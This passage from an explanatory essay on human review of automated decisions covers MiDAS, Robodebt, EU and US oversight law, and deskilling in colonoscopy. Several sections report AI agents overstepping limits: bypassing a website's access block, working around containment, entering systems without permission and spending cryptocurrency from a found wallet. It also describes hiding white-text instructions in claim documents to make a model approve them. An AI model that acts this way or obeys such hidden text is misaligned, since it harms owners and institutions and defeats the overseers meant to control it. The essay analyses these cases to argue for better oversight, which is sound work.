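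Reviewing every claim can still increase total errors. Suppose the reviewer catches 96 of the 120 errors in the irregular-pay group and misses every other error. She lowers the total only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 96 of the system's 9,782 correct decisions, or about 1%. She would do much better to leave the regular-pay claims to the system and decide the other 200 herself, which would cut total errors to 122. But to do that she has to know which group has the problem, and she can't tell that from the average error rate.

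### When the cases change

Distribution shift can create a group like this or make it larger. If a factory closes and its workers take casual jobs, claims from people with irregular pay might rise from 2% of the total to 10%. The system's error rate would then triple to 6.9% with no change to the software. The group would have to reach nearly 19% of all claims before the system's average error rate matched the caseworker's, so an office that waited until then to respond would be far too late.

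A reviewer sees this week's claims, so she may notice a change that a test on last year's claims would miss. To notice it in a single file, she must recognise that the claim is unusual and have some way to work out the right answer. Payslips with a different amount each week would give her both, but if the form has only one box for monthly income, the claim looks ordinary. Some changes are also as new to the reviewer as to the AI system. A doctor who has never seen a new disease may mistake it for flu, just as the system does.

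### One fault in every case

Faulty software repeats its mistake in every case that triggers it, whereas a caseworker who makes a mistake on one file may not make it on the next, and her colleague may not make it at all.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer program called MiDAS to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. It decided some cases by itself and referred others to staff. The state later re-examined the fraud findings that people hadn't appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

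| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The more commonly quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases handled by computer alone, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

All of these figures are shares of accusations, so they don't give the program's error rate, *e*, across all claims. In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought it had overpaid the person but found no intent to defraud. Accusing these people of fraud was nonetheless a serious mistake, because state law set penalties of 400% for fraud.

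The gap between 85% and 44% may exist because investigators dismissed many false accusations, or because the program referred cases with stronger evidence to them. If 85 of every 100 referred accusations were false, as among the rest, and investigators upheld all 15 true ones, they must have dismissed about 73 of the false ones to bring the false share of the remaining findings down to 44%. If the referred cases had stronger evidence, investigators may have dismissed hardly any. The state counted only the accusations that survived, so its figures are consistent with both explanations.

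The reason staff missed so many is clearer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first half of the cases with staff involvement and attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no work. An investigator with weekly payroll records would have seen the mistake, but one who had only the quarterly total, and whose agency treated averaging as normal, had no reason to look for it. Michigan has since passed a law that requires a person to verify every fraud finding, but a verifier without weekly wages could still approve the same error.

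Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also reports that a problem with importing records often left MiDAS without all the information it needed. A reviewer could have caught this if she had the original records, but not if she saw only the same incomplete data.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the averaging mistake with a full year's income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the share was higher, the agency asked the person to disprove the difference, and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income, would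 appear to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight he was on benefits.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He describes the scheme as little more than an existing data match from which the government had withdrawn human investigation. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the official inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people. A compliance officer who asked for fortnightly payslips could have cancelled many of these debts.

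Nobody had shown that either MiDAS or Robodebt was more accurate than the staff it replaced. The two programs are therefore evidence against removing human checks without that proof, but they provide little evidence about a system that has outperformed its reviewers in a fair test. Such a test would probably have stopped both programs. Checking a few hundred cases with complete pay records would have exposed the averaging error, and Carney points out that Australian departments already held data contradicting the assumption that people on benefits have steady incomes.

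### Inputs built to deceive

An error rate measured on ordinary cases can also be a poor guide to how often a system will fail when people try to cheat. Suppose a system is wrong on 1% of 10,000 honest claims, and a fraudster discovers a style of fake payslip that it always accepts. If he submits 500 claims with these payslips, the number of errors rises from 100 to 600.

The applicant might instead hide an instruction in the document, such as white text on a white page telling a language model to approve the claim. A reviewer who opened the file would see an ordinary page and a favourable recommendation. To notice the trick, she would have to see the text as the model received it, or check the claim with someone the applicant doesn't control, for example by phoning the employer. A single fake payslip can look perfect, so she might need to see it alongside others to notice that 500 payslips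 from different employers have the same layout.

Human review makes fraud harder, because the fraudster has to get past both the software and a person, and a trick that works on the software may not work on the person. Review adds no protection if the reviewer approves whatever the system recommends.

### Agents that do something else

An AI agent is a program that plans how to reach a goal and then carries out the plan, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a person asks for and what an agent does. The agent can misinterpret the goal, or choose a reasonable plan but carry it out in a way the person would not have accepted.

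Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its routine work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range, and the agent would have passed if the researchers had checked only its answer. They found the problem by going through its steps.

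In 2026, agents went much further beyond their instructions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without permission during research or testing. OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three blamed test environments that were connected to the internet by mistake.

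Some of these agents were doing ordinary research. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a government website blocked an OpenAI model that was looking for data on hospital beds. The model got around the block and downloaded records covering 24 years. A second AI model graded some answers correct and others incorrect, but didn't consistently flag how the first had obtained them. A human reviewer who saw only the answers could easily have missed this too. To notice the problem, she would have had to see that the website had refused access and know that the agent had no permission to bypass it.

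Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* (2026) reports that by May, the research nonprofit METR had recorded 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. These incidents show that such failures happen, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly over the same period.

### Why agents might always need oversight

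Passi and Singh argue that people will always need to oversee agents, because better agents fail less often but never stop failing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that some of these failures will be costly or impossible to undo. Developers can't test for all of them in advance, since the point of an agent is that it chooses its own steps, and people who review only the output will miss many of them. Mitchell and her co-authors conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it works. (Passi helped to write both works, so they are not independent support for each other.)

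They also argue that nobody has shown that better training will make agents reliable enough to do without oversight, and that training could even make things worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve any plan with a confident, readable summary, the next model may learn to write confident summaries instead of making better plans. Careless approval would then let one error through and also make future errors harder to spot.

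The argument for human review is stronger when it rests on how severe a failure could be than on the claim that agents will never stop failing. That claim doesn't by itself justify review, just as occasional faults in blood-counting machines don't justify recounting every sample by hand. But if one mistake could wipe out a company's records, even a reviewer who rarely catches anything may be worth paying.

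Neither work, however, supports requiring a person to approve each output. Passi and Singh call a human in the loop a "shallow picture of oversight", because a supervisor can step in usefully only if she understands the system, can see what it is doing and has the power to change it. Seeing what it is doing can be slow. In an example they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The record ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read.

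Asking for permission at every step has the opposite problem, since each request is quick to read but there are too many. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people facing constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. People can also turn the requests off without realising it. Mint reports that a technology reviewer, Matt Robb, gave Meta's Muse agent permission to act "Always", thinking it would still ask him before accepting an offer. It accepted $600 for his keyboard and sent the buyer his pickup address.

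### One file or many

Case-by-case review catches a failure soonest when the evidence is in the file. If a program bills a pensioner A$9 million, the first person to read the letter will stop it. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County protected some families by discounting wrong scores one call at a time, and they didn't need to know that a technical fault had caused them. Comparing many cases would have taken longer, because the office would first have had to collect enough wrong scores.

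But people can correct individual errors without noticing a pattern. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians rejected more than half of the failing AI's wrong answers, yet few participants mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable.

Caseworkers reviewing benefit claims can miss a pattern of errors that their pooled records would reveal. Suppose 20 caseworkers each review 500 claims, catching half of the system's errors and wrongly overriding 2% of its correct decisions. Each of them overrides about 15 claims, of which only three come from people with irregular pay, too few for anyone to see a pattern. If the office pooled their records, it would find that caseworkers had overridden 31% of irregular-pay claims and 2.5% of the others.

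So even mediocre reviewers can expose the problem if someone compares their decisions across the two groups. This requires the office to have recorded which claimants had irregular pay, and someone to think of dividing the claims that way. It also requires that the caseworkers don't make the same mistake as the system. If they averaged people's wages too, they would override both groups at about the same rate. The office wouldn't need them to review all 10,000 claims, since a well-chosen sample could reveal a gap this large.

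Two professors made this kind of comparison in Michigan. They warned the US Department of Labor about MiDAS, partly because it produced far more fraud findings per case than staff once had (Michigan Public, 2015). They could see that something might be wrong without knowing the right decision in any particular case. But the rise could also have meant that the program was better at detecting fraud, so someone still had to examine some of the files.

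Robodebt left an even simpler trace. Carney reports that when officials later had to find averaged debts among old tribunal cases, they looked for long runs of supposedly stable fortnightly earnings, because most people's earnings vary while they are on benefits. The search was slow because nobody had labelled the averaged debts, but a program could have looked for the same sign from the start.

Correcting single cases did little to stop the scheme, and comparing cases would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on the results. Only about one in 2,000 of the false debts reached an outside tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. According to Carney, the government avoided public attention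 by not appealing those decisions. The ombudsman, whose job was to look at the scheme as a whole, cleared it in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman's office beforehand.

Companies found many of the agent incidents by searching old records, but such searches also have limits. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search missed a fourth, which staff discovered later while preparing transcripts to share with METR. The search was still far better than none, because no team of reviewers could have read all of those transcripts closely as the tests ran. Searches also often happen late. Financiarul reports that OpenAI did not discover three of four incidents from June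 until August or September.

### Acts that nobody can undo

A two-month delay may be acceptable if the company only needs to correct a report, but not if the harm is permanent by then. In one of the OpenAI incidents, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it without the owner's permission. Only a check beforehand could have prevented this theft, though a comparison across many cases might help prevent the next one.

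Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend "action gating", which requires an agent to get explicit approval before it takes a step with serious consequences. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are irreversible, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every action would take about 67 hours a day, while checking only the irreversible ones would take 40 minutes. The reviewer could then spend longer on each and look at the steps that led up to it, since opening a file and writing an email can both look harmless until the agent attaches the file to the email.

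The agent can't be left to decide which of its actions need approval. The model that spent the cryptocurrency had raised the question of permission in its written reasoning, then justified the purchase by claiming that the wallet was probably abandoned. A bank's software could instead block every payment until a person approved it, even if the agent concluded that it had the authority to pay.

People can also easily overestimate how much harm an institution can undo. Michigan and Australia could both refund money, but many of the people wrongly accused in Michigan waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the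 official inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on how quickly the institution finds its mistakes. An office that discovers a fault within a week can restore a benefit before the rent is due. If it needs three months of decisions to see the pattern, the claimant may have lost her home by then, so the office should treat stopping a benefit as irreversible and have a person check first.

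## Who answers for a decision, and what the law requires

Some laws on human oversight require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Others require only that someone can step in while the system is running, or will reconsider a decision if the person affected complains. For most systems, the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions, although people often cite it as a law that puts a human in the loop.

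### European rules

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, assess borrowers or advise judges. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that an overseer be able to interpret an output correctly, override it and stop the system, among other things. Article 14 alone would not stop a bank from letting its system decide every loan while a supervisor watches the results.

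Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, so regulators and courts will have to decide how many an overseer can miss before the oversight stops being effective.

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Two trained people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

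None of these oversight rules applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities face a separate requirement. Once the rules apply, organisations that use high-risk AI must also assign oversight to people with the right competence and training. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment kept this duty.

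Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A human must therefore take part in these decisions unless the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the explicit consent of the person affected. Under the contract and consent exceptions, that person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

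Under European regulators' guidance, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Approvals that take a second or two would probably fail that test. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

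In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would remove a serious obstacle to automation, since a person could nearly always have made the decision.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation can now let a machine make most serious decisions without involving a human first, as long as it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention afterwards if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

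### American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have written their own. By the end of 2025, 21 states had passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare, according to a summary on Mondaq. Illinois, for example, bars AI from generating a treatment plan for a mental-health patient unless a licensed professional reviews and approves it.

Several states apply a similar rule to health insurance. California's SB 1120 forbids health plans to find a treatment medically unnecessary based on an algorithm alone and requires a clinician to review the case. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity and to use independent judgment. Because Arizona's rule covers only denials, software can still approve requests by itself. If an insurer would deny 1,000 of 10,000 requests, its doctors have to review only those 1,000. This protects patients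 from wrongful denials, the mistake that hurts them most, without delaying approvals.

The AI Act treats the use of AI in dismissals as high-risk, and California privacy regulations that take full effect in January 2027 also cover it. A business that lets software make such decisions must generally let workers opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The regulations don't apply if someone who understands the software's output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore choose between involving a person in every case, offering an opt-out and offering an appeal.

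| Rule | Human involvement before each decision | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Not required | Overseer can override or stop the system |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match, with some exceptions | Overseer can override or stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required for serious decisions unless an exception applies | Human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
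| UK 2025 Act | Not required for most decisions | Human intervention on request |
| Illinois, mental-health treatment plans | A professional approves each plan | |
| Arizona, insurance denials | A medical director reviews each denial | |
| California privacy regulations | Optional | Opt-out or appeal to a person |

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Accuracy is only one reason for these laws. People may also want someone to blame if a decision goes wrong, a hearing before someone who can change the decision, and a human to judge what matters most.

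Andrew Parsons, who gave the earlier example of two men with the same prostate cancer, and Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Boston study, make the medical case for human accountability in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a patient should accept, and clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals. Good doctors therefore sometimes depart from the textbook treatment, and someone has to answer for that decision. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that they see the doctor's lasting role as accountability, which means "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and taking responsibility for the choice afterwards.

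Parsons and Rodman also claim that a doctor who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. That is probably true, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. Just before an election, when the bail judges had more to lose than usual, they followed advice to detain more often, but misconduct barely changed. A doctor who fears blame may likewise order scans that protect her more than they help the patient.

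Their argument supports having a doctor choose the treatment with the patient, but it doesn't show that she must also approve every diagnosis or scan report an AI system produces along the way. They hold that her responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome, so a hurried signature wouldn't be enough.

A hearing lets the person affected say what the file leaves out, and many people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they feel that someone has listened. Mandatory human review usually doesn't include a hearing. A caseworker who approves 100 files a day may never speak to any of the claimants.

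Some value judgments don't need to be made case by case. A legislature could decide once, in public, how many people a city should detain needlessly to prevent one violent crime, and set the algorithm's threshold to match. If it leaves that decision to 62 judges, they will treat similar defendants differently. But no legislature can foresee every reason for mercy, so a person needs to be allowed to make exceptions, for example when someone misses a benefits deadline because her child is in intensive care.

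### A right to a good machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that such reasons justify a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to treat people as individuals, and wider harms to society. He argues that none of them separates people from machines clearly enough. Human officials also make unexplained decisions and rely on generalisations, and a machine-based process can allow people to submit evidence.

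Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Huq uses "well-calibrated" to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as statistical calibration, which means that predicted outcomes occur at the stated rate. For example, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk of reoffending would go on to reoffend. The right would direct attention to how an agency built and tested its system, which affects every case.

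That would have helped against Robodebt, because one challenge to income averaging could have exposed the fault in all the debts. But even a sound system makes mistakes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system estimates that each of 1,000 benefit claimants has a 95% chance of being ineligible, and the office stops paying all of them. Fifty of them are eligible. Under Huq's right, those 50 would know that the process was good on average, but each would also need a way to show that it was wrong about her.

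### When the reviewer takes the blame

Requiring a person to sign can also put blame in the wrong place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

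One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and they cut back the cooling water. The official inquiry named their actions as a major cause, although it also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about complacency, a predictable result of watching a car that usually drives well. The operator deserved some blame, but Uber controlled more of the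 conditions that made the crash likely.

Mandatory review can put a reviewer in a similar position even if she does her job honestly. Suppose she reviews 10,000 outputs, 100 of which contain errors, and catches half of those errors. She has then signed off on 50 of the AI's mistakes. In a lawsuit over one of them, the court will look at a single file, where the error may seem obvious, and may not learn how many other files she had to finish that day. Her employer decided how much time she had, and the developer decided how much of the AI's reasoning she could see.

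Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, would shift more of the burden to institutions by making them show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Doctors' organisations want to shift the burden to developers.

### Doctors and developers

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how it should regulate medical devices built on generative AI. The FDA's discussion paper is neither a policy nor a draft policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a function that a clinician continuously supervises would be treated differently from one that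 acts alone.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks that the rating reflect whether a human reviews the output before it reaches the patient, and how qualified that reviewer is.

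These requests are compatible, but together they show how a crumple zone could form. If having a reviewer lowers a device's risk rating, the maker has a reason to include one even if the reviewer catches few errors. When a patient is harmed, the maker can then point out that a doctor approved the output. The FDA could reduce this problem by counting a reviewer as a safeguard only if the maker has measured how many of the device's errors reviewers catch.

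The providers are right that makers can test a device on thousands of patients, while a doctor sees only her own. But the maker doesn't control everything that happens in a hospital. If a doctor uses a tool for children that its maker tested only on adults, she or the hospital should answer for that. Many makers also build on another company's general-purpose model and know little about how that company trained it. The FDA is considering letting model developers give it information in confidence. The device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

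The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, published a more useful principle in October. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the principle would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under it, a doctor would answer for ignoring an allergy she knew about, a hospital for giving her 30 seconds per case, and a maker for concealing that its device often fails with elderly patients.

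In November the AMA adopted a policy on lawsuits that calls for the law to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation, and to make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Five months earlier it had called for physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage, as Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports. Doctors would keep authority over the AI while makers paid for its defects. That is reasonable if a defect is something a careful doctor couldn't have found. It leaves open the difficult case in which a doctor follows wrong advice from a product that is as accurate as its maker promised.

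Protecting only the doctors who reject an AI's recommendation could also make decisions worse. Suppose a doctor is unsure about 100 recommendations, each a choice between two treatments, and the AI is right about 90 of them. If she rejects all 100 because that is legally safer, she avoids 10 errors and makes 90.

Liability may currently push doctors to accept AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge hypothetical malpractice cases. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted its advice more leniently than one who rejected it. Legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice might correct that imbalance. But a law that based liability only on whether the doctor's choice was reasonable, whether she accepted or rejected the advice, would give her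 less reason to put her legal safety ahead of the patient.

### Appeal after the decision

A right to appeal to a person could often replace human approval beforehand, and it gives the person affected a better hearing. The reviewer also gets a more useful set of cases, because people who have suffered a mistake are more likely to complain. In the earlier example, an office decided to stop 10,000 people's benefits, 100 of them wrongly, and 400 people objected, including 60 of those 100. The error rate among the objections is 15%, compared with 1% overall.

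Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions.

| | Reviews all 10,000 | Reviews 400 objections |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions she makes wrong | 198 | 7 |
| Errors that remain | 248 | 77 |

She would probably do better than this on appeals, because claimants can bring payslips or medical letters that the system never had. She might also be too sympathetic, but she would have to wrongly restore benefits in nearly 9% of the other 340 cases before she added more errors than she removed.

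The weakness of relying on appeals is that most people don't make them. The health research organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance that the US government funds mainly for older people. In 2023, these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed just under a tenth of all denials. Some reversals may have resulted from new paperwork rather than an insurer's mistake, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. But if even a fifth of the unappealed denials were wrong, that would be about 565,000 requests, compared with the roughly 306,000 that appeals changed.

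For an appeal to work, people need to be told, in a language they understand, that a decision was made about them, why it was made, and how to challenge it. A Robodebt claimant would know exactly what to dispute if told "we divided your annual income equally between 26 fortnights", but "your income does not match our records" is too vague. The office claiming the debt should have to justify it, instead of making people find payslips from years ago to disprove it. People who are ill or can't read the letter need someone who can appeal for them.

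The reviewer needs the original records, enough time and the power to change the result, and shouldn't answer to the manager whose decision she is checking. If an appeal reveals a fault that could affect other people, the office should have to search for their cases and correct them without waiting for more complaints. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt, by contrast, did little for people who hadn't appealed.

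Whether an appeal is enough may depend on its timing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. The earlier condition for when review is worthwhile uses much the same quantities. An office that keeps paying until it decides the appeal can avoid much of the harm that worried the court in *Goldberg*.

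When the system makes the decisions, nobody approves each one, so someone still has to be made answerable for mistakes. A named official could be responsible for deploying the system, for its error rate and for how the office handles appeals. The official would have more control over those things than a reviewer has over the 50 missed errors, so holding the official responsible would be fairer and might do more to prevent the next mistake.

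Appeals can't help someone who doesn't know about the mistake. A claimant notices when her payments stop, but a patient whose scan the system wrongly marks as clear has no reason to complain until she becomes ill. People also won't appeal against a benefit they shouldn't have received. An institution that relies on appeals will learn mostly about mistakes that people can see and want to reverse, so it needs another way to find missed cancers and payments made in error.

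## Review as practice and as backup for AI failure

Mandatory review could be justified even where reviewers add more errors than they remove, because it may preserve fallback capacity, the ability of people to do the work when the AI fails or is withdrawn. If a hospital's AI system breaks down, or the hospital withdraws it after finding a fault, someone has to read that day's scans. Doctors who review scans every day may be better prepared for this than doctors who haven't looked at one for years.

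The argument that human review prepares staff to take over if the AI fails assumes that approving answers keeps people able to produce them, but there is little evidence for this. It also assumes that an organisation with enough staff to check the AI's work has enough to replace it, which is false wherever checking a case is much faster than deciding it.

### Operators who only watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that operators gradually lose their skill when computers handle the routine control of an industrial plant and people mostly watch for trouble. When these operators take manual control, their adjustments may overshoot, and they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction. They usually take control because something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

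An operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge added that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Former manual operators ran the automated plants of her day, and she reported concern that the next generation would never acquire the skills those plants depended on.

This is a good reason to keep people in practice, but it is a poor argument for mandatory review, because the operators who lost their skills were already supervising the machine. Managers sometimes made them write down readings to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that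 was impossible. Where a plant could stop cheaply and safely, she preferred to let it stop, which removes the need for anyone to take over.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The evidence shows how experts perform without AI once they are used to having it, though this isn't quite mandatory review, because the doctor searches for adenomas as well as checking the AI's marks.

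*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

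A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

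| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result has several possible explanations besides lost skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients also differed, although the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen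 Mary University of London, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall in detection.

Lack of practice is an especially unlikely cause. These doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and they did nearly half of their examinations unaided after AI was introduced. If AI did make them worse, it probably changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps.

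The doctors' detection rate with AI was also lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. A loss of skill that the AI only partly offset could also explain the figures, and this is how Budzyń and colleagues interpret them. They add that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit if the doctors working without it have already lost skill. In a reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues (2025), three of the Polish study's authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

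The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came, on average, about 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, and their final figures cover several months of work, while the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may eventually disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws a system permanently. But if the system fails suddenly, the doctors have no time to readjust, and the Polish figures are closer to what the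 hospital would face.

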